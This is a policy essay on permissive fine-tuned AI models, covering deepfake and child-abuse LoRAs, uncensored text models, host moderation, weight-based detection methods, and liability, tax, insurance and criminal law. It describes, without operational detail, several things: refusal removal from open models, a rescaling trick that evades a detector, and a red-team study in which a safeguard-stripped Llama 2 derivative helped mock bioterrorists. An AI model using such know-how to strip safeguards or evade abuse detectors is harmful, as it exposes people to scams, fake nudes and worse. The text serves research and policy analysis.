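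The earlier round of restrictions is harder to defend. A drawing of two fictional adults with an unusual fetish has no victim, even if most people find it unpleasant. Civitai removed such content because payment firms objected, and removing it did not help the people depicted in deepfakes.

The loss of card payments also hurt creators whose work nobody had complained about. By Civitai's figures, the number of Buzz buyers fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned its safe-for-work version into a separate site that accepts cards, and kept adult content on the main site, where paying is harder. It also stopped people from using free Buzz to make sexual images. This arrangement preserves most of the variety, though it somewhat inconveniences adults who want lawful sexual material. The business also survived, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026)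 lists new features as late as November 2026.

To avoid another such dispute, Civitai announced plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site under their own rules, outside the control of any payment processor or government. Communities could then experiment with different rules, as defenders of variety want. But any future ban on deepfake models would need the agreement of every community that hosts them.

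### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face relies more on judgement. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the central principle, including consent to how others represent a person's identity. Its older *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing competing considerations in each case. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the company bans all sexual material involving minors and requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their content to produce child exploitation or pro-terror material.

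Hugging Face's rules on adults are less clear. They ban sexual content made without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in them that explicitly forbids a model of a real person. A LoRA of an actress produces sexual images only if a user asks for them, so the re-uploaded models may not break the rules as written. 404 Media asked Hugging Face several times how it would treat these models and got no reply.

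Even models that clearly break Hugging Face's rules have stayed up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, with explicit file names that a simple search would find.

The reporting procedure may be part of the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. That works well for a licensing dispute or a broken file, but a woman who finds a model of herself would have to draw strangers' attention to it to complain.

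Hugging Face also lets people run models in a browser, through small hosted apps called Spaces. AI Forensics tested the nine most used image-editing Spaces. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation. The 3% must describe a larger group, since one tool in nine would be 11%. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) adds that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

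This failure is easier to fix than the problem of downloads. Nobody can filter requests to a model running on someone's own computer, but these tools run on Hugging Face's site, so the company can filter requests much as Grok's operator can. It could require a filter on every image-editing app without deleting any models. Researchers and artists could still download the files, so the loss of variety would be very small, and people who can't run a model themselves would lose an easy way to abuse someone.

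GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy is clearer than either host's rule. It forbids projects that are designed for, or encourage, making sexual images of people without their consent, and moderators look at how a project is configured and marketed. Because the rule depends on a project's purpose, it allows depictions of Indiana Jones and satire of Putin. It is also easier to evade than Civitai's, because naming a file "Test model" removes most of the evidence of its purpose.

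On the whole, Hugging Face's approach has kept nearly all the variety of fine-tunes available but prevented little of the harm. It evidently tolerates models that merely refuse less, since 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind there. That is reasonable, given how little evidence ties those models to particular victims, but leaving up models that generate pornography of named women is much harder to justify.

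### Copies that survive removal

If Hugging Face decided to remove permissive text models, it would also have to deal with copies of them. Redistributors had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times by March 2026, and 10a Labs concludes that models persist even after their makers' pages disappear.

Copies make a model much harder to remove. Suppose a host has an 80% chance of finding and deleting each file it looks for, independent of the others. It would remove a model that exists as one file 80% of the time, but it would remove an original and both of its copies only 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Popular makers' models are even harder to remove because they have more copies. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 repackagings, more than nine each on average. For a model with ten files in total, the chance of removing them all is about 11%.

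The chances are not really independent, though, because a few accounts do much of the redistribution. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackagings, and the largest alone made 36%. A host that acted against those three would remove 4,205 files. About 3,960 would remain, an average of 1.1 per original, so many models would still have a copy somewhere. But the largest account makes some of its repackagings on request, and its users would have to wait for someone else to take over.

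Banning the three accounts would affect lawful work to very different degrees. About 80% of the largest account's models are uncensored. The third largest had repackaged 364 uncensored models among more than 26,000, so banning it would remove dozens of ordinary models for every uncensored one. Deleting only the 364 uncensored models would be far better.

The second largest account had made 936 repackagings, 11% of the total. 10a Labs reports that its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, but does not say who removed them or why. Checking how many of those models are still available from other accounts would help show whether such removals work, but no one appears to have done this.

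Another point of control is Ollama, which appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications that 10a Labs found, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. If Ollama stopped offering Dolphin by default but kept it available to anyone who looked, many developers would probably use its replacement without noticing. This would do little to stop a determined fraudster, but it would hardly reduce variety, and the people still using Dolphin would have chosen it.

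All of this concerns text models, and there is little evidence that they harm outsiders. Removing them in bulk would inconvenience novelists and security researchers, and nobody has been able to show that it would have a benefit. Targeting prolific uploaders would be more useful for models of real people, since such uploaders had supplied nearly all of those on Civitai.

### Testing a model without making an image

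A host in the United States that wants to block models made for child sexual abuse material can't test them the usual way, by prompting them and looking at the output, because generating this material is illegal whatever the reason. Uploaders' descriptions don't help much either. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 image LoRAs on one large host and found detailed training records for only 21% of them. Uploaders can also falsify what they write.

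Researchers at MIT and the child-safety charity Thorn developed a way round this. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing. Image models of this type start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. The test loads a LoRA into its base model, feeds in noise without any written request, and records the activity inside the model at each step. It never converts the result into a picture. Averaging the recordings gives a profile of the LoRA:

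Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the LoRA, νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, and Hₜ is the internal activity at step t out of T. A simple classifier, trained on LoRAs whose content is known, then identifies which kind of LoRA the profile most resembles. The idea is that training on explicit pictures shifts a model's internal activity in a recognisable direction even when nobody asks for anything explicit.

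The team first tried to separate LoRAs trained on adult pornography from harmless ones. With about 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai, Gaussian probing scored 0.924, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A rival method that used only the raw numbers in the file scored 0.920. The team then disguised the files by changing the size of those numbers without changing what the LoRAs did. The rival method's score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943.

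The main test used LoRAs known to be made for child abuse material. Authorised organisations held them, and the researchers never possessed them. The test caught every one. The last column below gives the highest miss rate consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

| Base model | Abusive LoRAs tested | Caught | Harmless LoRAs wrongly flagged | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
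| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | under 1% | up to 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | under 1% | up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.2% | up to 4% |

Zewe's MIT news article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes this as "100 percent accuracy", which leaves out the false alarms. The test also flagged a few per cent of the adult LoRAs, though Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of those may have been trained on abuse material and could be correct detections. The article also repeats the mistaken figure of 1.5 million reports of AI-generated abuse material.

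False alarms matter because abusive uploads are rare. If a host receives 100,000 LoRAs and one in 1,000 is abusive, the test catches all 100 but, at the 4.2% error rate, also flags about 4,200 harmless ones, or 42 for each correct detection. If only one in 10,000 is abusive, the ratio rises to about 420 to one. The limit in the worked example was 98 wrongful removals per correct one, well above the first ratio but below the second. Many people would set a much higher limit for child abuse than for fraud, however.

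The real proportion depends partly on what the host counts. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on Civitai designed for photorealistic images of minors. But Wagner and Cetinic found that about 5.6% of the site's most popular models with readable training captions contained terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Many makers caption their training pictures with software based on an anime site's vocabulary, so a good part of this material is probably drawn.

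A host could hold back a flagged upload, rather than delete it, while staff look at the captions and the uploader's other files, but they can't generate a picture to settle the matter. The test result may also help investigators, since *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that treating a model as illegal requires evidence that someone specialised it for this purpose.

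Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, went a step further and read the LoRA's file without running the model at all. A LoRA changes each part of the base model by adding a table of numbers ΔW. In the simplest case

ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a determines when the change takes effect, w is what it adds to the picture, and γ is its strength. Standard algebra recovers the direction of w whatever the strength, so disguising the file by rescaling it doesn't help. This needs no specialised processor, which makes it cheap enough to run on every upload. On 300 LoRAs of faces, the method told children, youths and adults apart with a score of 0.993.

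The institute worked only with harmless LoRAs, so it has not shown that the method detects abuse. A parent might well make a LoRA of their own child for a birthday card, and a test for age alone would flag it. The MIT and Thorn result is more important for now because it involved harmful models.

Both methods detect content, so they work only when the content itself is the offence. Sexual images of adults are an offence when the person shown did not consent, and the file does not show whether they did. A LoRA that an adult performer made of herself could look the same to a screening tool as one that a stranger made of her. Hosts will need a separate way to check consent, or a blanket ban like Civitai's.

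Suriyakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their test covers only LoRAs trained directly on abusive material, not merged models, combinations of several LoRAs, or complete models. They warn that, without clear policies and human oversight, automatic filtering could drift into censorship. Civitai's history makes this risk more plausible. Gaussian probing also detects lawful adult pornography, so a host under pressure from a payment processor could use it to remove everything sexual. If hosts used the test only against child abuse material, they would lose almost no variety that anyone would want to defend. But the test would run on public hosts, and offenders exchange the worst models on hidden forums.

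### Safeguards in the model itself

Since screening can't reach private copies, some researchers would rather prevent developers from releasing models that are easy to misuse. One approach is to filter the training data so the model never learns the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that in several studies, filtering out a whole scientific field greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, and the effect survived some later fine-tuning. Results vary with the method, though, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A successful filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but also threw out many harmless documents.

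Filtering is much less effective against the harms with identifiable victims. Casper and colleagues found that it doesn't produce lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Writing a scam letter also doesn't require dangerous knowledge that a developer could filter out. It takes the same skill as writing a warm, persuasive message to a customer, so a developer could only prevent it by making the model bad at writing.

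Image models have a similar problem because they can combine concepts they learned separately. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) as showing that filtering is not fully effective for this reason. Wagner and Cetinic also point out that cleaning the large public datasets developers train on has limited effect when someone can fine-tune the model on a small private set of photographs.

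For people who want models with varied values, filtering has the advantage of removing knowledge while leaving norms alone. A developer could leave out information about biological weapons and still let a Catholic hospital or a right-to-die society tune the model to its own convictions. But filtering also hurts people who have a legitimate need for the missing knowledge, most seriously in computer security, where attackers and defenders need to know much the same things.

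The other approach is to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. A related technique makes a finished image model "unlearn" a concept, but Suriyakumar and colleagues cite several studies in which it proved unreliable for models that people can download. It is better suited to Civitai's online generator, which uses a form of it to block child abuse material, because users there can't alter the model.

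Refusals are easy to remove from current text models. Weidmann's tool does it with a single command. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, editing Llama to remove its refusals left some in place but damaged its moral judgement.

Whether extra resistance to fine-tuning would help depends on whether each user has to do the fine-tuning. One skilled person can remove a general model's safeguards, and everyone else can download the result. If that takes $10,000 of computing and 10,000 people use the model, the cost is $1 each, so the resistance loses most of its effect. A boy who wants fake nudes of a classmate can't rely on a stranger's work in the same way, because nobody has published a LoRA of her. He has to make one himself, and he might give up if the base model resisted that kind of training.

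A model that resisted all fine-tuning would severely limit variety, since it would block the Catholic hospital as well as the boy. Perplexity could not have made R1 1776 from such a model. Developers would need a model that resists training on sexual images of real people and accepts nearly everything else, and current methods are nowhere near that selective. Even if they built one, people would still have the older image models.

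## Whether liability, insurance or criminal law can make someone pay

When Civitai deletes a model of an actress, fewer strangers can make sexual images of her, but nobody compensates her for the images that already exist. Taxes, lawsuits and compulsory insurance could in principle raise money for victims and give whoever causes the harm a reason to cause less of it. But someone has to pay, and it isn't obvious who that should be when five or six parties stand between a model's developer and the victim.

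### Taxes, bargains and lawsuits

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state should tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidise those that benefit them. In the textbook version, the tax equals the harm from one more unit. If each tonne of steel causes £3 of soot damage, the steelmaker pays £3 a tonne and makes only the steel that is worth its full cost, including the damage. The treasury doesn't need to know how to make cleaner steel, because the tax gives the steelmaker a reason to find out. Defenders of varied AI values should like such a tax if anyone could set it correctly, because it would make developers pay for the harm they cause to others and otherwise leave them free to experiment.

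Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that a tax may be unnecessary when the two sides can bargain. Suppose a rancher earns $50 by letting his cattle roam, but they trample $80 worth of a neighbouring farmer's corn. If the farmer has the right to keep the cattle out, the rancher won't pay $80 to let them roam. If the rancher has the right to let them roam, the farmer will offer him between $50 and $80 to fence them in. The cattle are fenced in either way, and the law determines only who pays. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and he cared a good deal about how that affects the outcome.

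For permissive derivatives, bargaining is usually impractical. The target of a scam can't negotiate with a stranger who hasn't written to her yet. Where the two sides do know each other, bargaining can amount to blackmail, as when a girl pays a classmate to delete a fake nude of her. One bargain that could work is for an adult performer to license a LoRA of her own face for a fee, provided that hosts could reliably check that the licence was genuine.

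Steven Shavell, a legal economist, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after something goes wrong. Rules work better when the person responsible would probably never be sued or couldn't pay for the harm, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof". Someone who owns $10,000 has no more to lose from causing a $1 million injury than from causing a $10,000 one, so the threat of a suit gives him too little reason to be careful.

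The fraudsters and teenage boys who misuse these models are often hard to find and unable to pay damages, which is a strong reason to prefer rules to liability. But a regulator knows very little about which of several thousand unusual models will turn out to be valuable, and that is a reason to keep the rules narrow.

### Who could foresee, prevent and pay for the harm

The table applies three tests to each participant in the chain.

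| | Can foresee the harm? | Can prevent it? | Can afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In general terms | Only before release | Usually |
| Modifier | Yes for a model built for abuse, vaguely for a general one | By not publishing | Rarely |
| Host | Once someone reports or screens a file | On its own site | The large ones can |
| Application | Yes, if it looks at how customers use it | By filtering requests and closing accounts | Sometimes |
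| User | Yes | Completely | Rarely |

A developer that releases a model's weights can foresee that people will make permissive versions. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) note in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that people published "uncensored" versions of Meta's small Llama 2 model within two days of its release. But the developer can't tell which of its millions of downloaders will defraud someone. If it had to pay for everything they did, it would be safest to keep the weights closed. The Swiss court and Perplexity would then lose their modified models too, and the developer would have little reason to prevent that because it never earned anything from them.

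People who modify models differ in how much they know about the harm that will follow. Someone who trains a LoRA on photographs of a classmate to generate nude images of her knows exactly what harm he is preparing, while Dolphin's makers know only that some of their users will be criminals. Neither is likely to have much money. The fine-tuning that produced Spicyboros, a permissive derivative of the largest Llama 2 model, cost about $200, according to Gopal and colleagues, so someone can make such a model without owning anything worth suing for.

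Liability fits hosts and application operators better. A host can't inspect every upload closely, but it can remove a file once someone reports it, so a court could reasonably hold it responsible for reported files it leaves up. An operator that runs the model on its own servers could notice an account sending thousands of near-identical love letters. Liability would give the operator a reason to monitor accounts, but a novelist who chose the service for its privacy would lose some of that privacy.

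The user knows the most and could prevent the harm without effort or expense. If victims could always find him and he could always pay, there would be little need to involve anyone else.

### A charge equal to the average harm

A government that can't tell good derivatives from bad ones might charge every maker the same amount. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 derivatives was worth 5 units to its users. Twenty did 400 units of harm each and the other 980 did 1 unit each, for an average of 8.98. A charge equal to that average would exceed the value of every derivative, including the 980 that did more good than harm.

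Suppose each maker could collect the full 5 units from users, and the government charges each one 8.98. The makers of the 980 nearly harmless derivatives publish under their own names, so they owe the full amount. They would each lose 3.98 units by continuing, so they stop. The makers of the twenty abusive ones are anonymous, and the government catches only 2% of them. Their expected charge is 0.02 × 8.98, or about 0.18, so they continue. Only the abusive models remain, and the net value is 20 × (5 − 400) = −7,900, compared with −3,980 if the government had done nothing.

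| Charge | Derivatives that remain | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 1,000 | −3,980 |
| Each maker's own harm, always collected | The 980 | +3,920 |
| Average harm, always collected | None | 0 |
| Average harm, but only 2% of abusive makers pay | The 20 | −7,900 |
| Each maker's own harm, but only 1% of abusive makers pay | All 1,000 | −3,980 |

The last row shows that a charge can fail to deter even when each model's harm is measured perfectly. A charge of 400 with a 1% chance of collection has an expected cost of 4, which is less than the 5 units the abusive maker gains. The usual remedy is to multiply the penalty by 100, which brings the expected cost back to 400. But if the maker owns only 100 units, the expected cost is at most 1 unit, however large the fine.

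The example also favours the tax by assuming that makers collect what their models are worth, when most give them away. A hobbyist whose only reward is other hobbyists' respect, worth perhaps half a unit to him, would abandon a harmless model rather than pay even the correct charge of 1, and society would lose a net benefit of 4. Pigou would have the government subsidise the benefit as well as tax the harm. The government would then need to measure both, and download counts are a poor measure of either.

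### What a tax collector could measure

The practical difficulties are those that Faivre and Cen raise about AI taxes in general. A tax needs a measurable base. Electricity and water use are the easiest to measure because utilities already meter them, but even then it is hard to separate AI's use from that of other computing. The government also has to choose between taxing the developer, the company deploying the model and the owner of the data centre, any of which may move to a country with lower taxes.

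No tax base for permissive derivatives would match the harm they do well. A tax on downloads would fall heavily on a company whose server fetches a model at every restart, but would miss a fraudster who copies the file from a friend. A tax on computing would collect almost nothing from a $200 fine-tune. A tax on what people generate through paid services is more promising, because companies such as Venice already bill for it.

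At Venice's listed price of $0.90 per million output tokens, a 500-token scam letter costs about a twentieth of a cent. A tax of $20 per million tokens, about 22 times the price, would add one cent per letter, which might deter a mass mailer with thin margins. A novelist who generated five million tokens would pay $100 in tax on a $4.50 bill. A fraudster could avoid the tax by running the same model at home. He could also stay with Venice and write to people one at a time, because an extra cent per letter is trivial to a romance scammer who expects to make thousands of dollars from a victim.

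Faivre and Cen want taxes on AI to correct behaviour, compensate those who bear the costs and pay for oversight. The last two aims don't require the rate to match the harm. A levy low enough to drive nobody away could still support hotlines, screening tools and the victims of offenders the police never find.

### Insurance for released weights

The best-known proposal to make developers of open-weight models pay came from researchers worried about biological weapons. Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people to play would-be bioterrorists and ask two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They spent one to three hours on the task, with instructions to make their bad intentions obvious. Meta's version usually refused, while Spicyboros, which the team had trained further on virology papers, nearly always tried to help. No participant ended up with everything needed, but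 one came very close. The experiment had no group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much the permissive model added to what people could have found anyway.

The team then considered who would have to pay if a terrorist used such a model to start a pandemic. They thought that even under the draft EU law of the time, the unknown person who tuned and published the derivative would be liable, not the company that released the weights. They proposed treating developers more like the owners of nuclear power plants. A developer that released its weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe above a set level of deaths or economic damage, whoever caused it. It would also have to carry insurance and would face severe criminal penalties if it didn't.

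Insurance deals with the problem of people who modify a model and can't pay for the harm it causes, by having an insurer pay instead. It also leaves most experiments alone, because a model with no feasible route to a catastrophe would cost little or nothing to insure. The government wouldn't have to design the safety tests, since developers who wanted a lower premium would hire good evaluators to persuade the insurer that their models were safe.

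The insurer would still have to set a premium. If it put the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at one in 10,000, the fair premium would be $100 million. If that estimate were off by a factor of ten, the fair premium could be $10 million or $1 billion, and there are no past claims to narrow the range. No insurer could pay for a pandemic in full either, which is presumably why the proposal allows for a cap like the one in American nuclear law. The public would bear any losses above the cap.

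A national insurance rule also doesn't bind foreign developers. Many permissive derivatives already start from Chinese models, so an American rule might shift people toward modifying foreign models more than it reduces the number of permissive derivatives.

Scams and fake nudes pose nearly the opposite problem from a pandemic. The losses are frequent and modest, which insurers are good at pricing, but they are hard to trace to a particular model. Car insurance works because the losses are frequent and modest and the insurer knows which cars were in the crash. Suppose that permissive derivatives contribute to 100,000 scams a year at $2,000 each, or $200 million. A catastrophe policy that covers only losses above $500 million would never pay out. If lawmakers abolished the threshold but victims could trace only one scam in 1,000 to a particular model, the insurer would face 100 claims worth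 $200,000 in total. The premium would reflect a thousandth of the harm, so the developer would have almost no reason to change anything.

### Britain's ban on image generators

Criminal law can punish offenders who couldn't afford to pay damages. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, and to directors who knowingly allow their company to commit it.

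The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. The Home Office says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence won't criminalise AI developers and targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose. Some sell the results for what the department calls significant profits. One anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

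A host escapes liability if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed the file promptly after finding out. This is close to the rule that economic analysis supports, because the host must act on what it knows but doesn't have to guess. The Act gives defences to the police, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, but universities and charities that want to test such models will need permission under a separate scheme.

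The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but this offence takes effect only on a date that ministers set by regulation. In late August, the official text still marked the section as not in force. Until the section is in force, British police can prosecute people for the images but not for the model.

Parliament has made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence came into force on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, and it applies even to people who make an image at home and never share it. The 2026 Act adds offences for those who make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office published police guidance on them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. According to *Online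 Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, these offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The summary also describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

Laws are harder to enforce than to pass. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, the need for data from platforms and international borders can all hinder prosecutions. Its examples come from investigations of images made with Grok. Cases involving a downloaded model are likely to be even harder to prosecute, because no operator has records to hand over.

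### Europe's ban and its two tests

The European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems*, so regulators have had only a few days to enforce it. Under the AI Act, companies that break such a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

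According to the law firm Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use the system to make them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The prohibition also covers deployers who use a system for this purpose, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. But the AI Act doesn't count a private individual acting for personal reasons as a deployer, so a boy who makes fake nudes of classmates on his laptop is a matter for national criminal law.

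The intended-purpose test is narrow and barely reduces variety. The other test could be very broad. Anyone can foresee that people will use an open image model to make fake nudes, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. If regulators demand safeguards that resist removal, no open image model could comply with current techniques. If they accept safeguards that work only until someone removes them, the rule will barely affect derivatives unless regulators also pursue the people who make them. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" doesn't settle which standard they will choose.

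It is also uncertain how far the ban applies to a model file distributed on its own. The AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, not a system in itself. The image-editing apps that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face look like systems, since anyone can use them in a browser. It is less clear whether a LoRA counts as one, since it does nothing until someone loads it into other software.

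The AI Act's general rules are unlikely to affect people who modify models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Gopal and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing to train the largest Llama 2 would cost $3 million to $6 million. A third of that is $1 million to $2 million, or 5,000 to 10,000 times what Spicyboros cost. The threshold spares the Catholic hospital pointless paperwork, but it also exempts nearly every permissive derivative, because the amount of computing used has very little to do with the harm that follows.

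The EU's revised product liability rules, which national governments must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption covers most hobbyists' models. A victim suing a commercial supplier would still have to show that the model was defective, which is hard to show when a permissive model writes a scam letter on request, because it is working as its maker intended.

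A separate European directive would make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for child abuse material. IWF (2026) welcomed a political agreement on it on 23 June. Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* notes that the directive still needed formal adoption at that point, and the WeProtect Global Alliance expected adoption in the autumn. National parliaments then have to write the directive into their own law, so prosecutions under it probably won't begin soon.

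### The United States

American federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

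The Act helps a woman who finds a fake of herself on a social network, but it does much less about what happens before someone posts it. Making a picture and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, and neither is publishing a LoRA of her face, since a LoRA is not an image. For the same reason, she probably can't use the 48-hour rule to make Hugging Face remove the model.

The Constitution may also limit what Congress can ban. Federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who did not exist. In February 2025 a district judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending some to a minor, went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling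 doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning doesn't extend to images of real children, which the Supreme Court has long allowed states to punish people for possessing. But if higher courts accept that reasoning, a US ban on merely possessing a generator, like Britain's, could face a similar challenge.

The lawsuits over Grok fit what Shavell's analysis predicts, since the plaintiffs all knew whom to sue. No maker of a permissive open-weight derivative seems to have had to compensate a victim in any public case.

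### Prohibition or price

Putting a price on an activity lets it continue. Nearly everyone wants models built to depict child abuse gone altogether, so the law should prohibit them instead.

Imprisonment can also deter people who have too little money to be deterred by a charge like the one in the worked example. The abusive maker in that example owned 100 units and had a 1% chance of being caught, so his expected loss from even the largest fine was 1 unit. If he dreads a prison sentence as much as losing 1,000 units, his expected loss is equivalent to 10 units, which is more than the 5 he gains, and he stops. Real offenders may not calculate like this, and some will think they have no chance of being caught.

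The drawback is that a prohibition has to describe the forbidden purpose accurately. Britain's child-abuse offence does this fairly well, because hardly anyone adapts a model for that purpose by accident. A ban on models "without adequate safeguards" is a much greater threat to the variety of models, since it could cover one that only writes about murder and drug use. The British offence is easiest to defend when the purpose is visible in the training images, the settings or the way someone advertises the model. Offenders can hide some of that evidence, but a vaguer offence would catch many novelists and few additional offenders.

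General permissive text models fall outside any such prohibition. There is also no good way yet to set a charge for them, because no one has measured the harm they add, and a charge based on a guess would fall mostly on makers who publish openly. Suing the fraudster, or an application that ignored clear signs of fraud, seems better than putting a charge on the model.

A small levy could still help victims whom the courts can't. American vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease it protects against, and the money compensates people injured by vaccines, who don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Suppose, in the worked example, that prohibition removes 19 of the 20 abusive derivatives. A levy of half a unit on each of the 980 others would raise 490 units, enough to cover the 400 units of harm from the remaining abusive one. If prohibition removed none of the 20, the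 same levy would cover about 6% of the 8,000 units of harm they cause. Commercial hosts and applications would have to pay the levy, because hobbyists have no revenue to tax, and some of those businesses would threaten to move abroad. But a victim could apply to the fund without first finding out which model someone had used, which she would have to do to bring a lawsuit.
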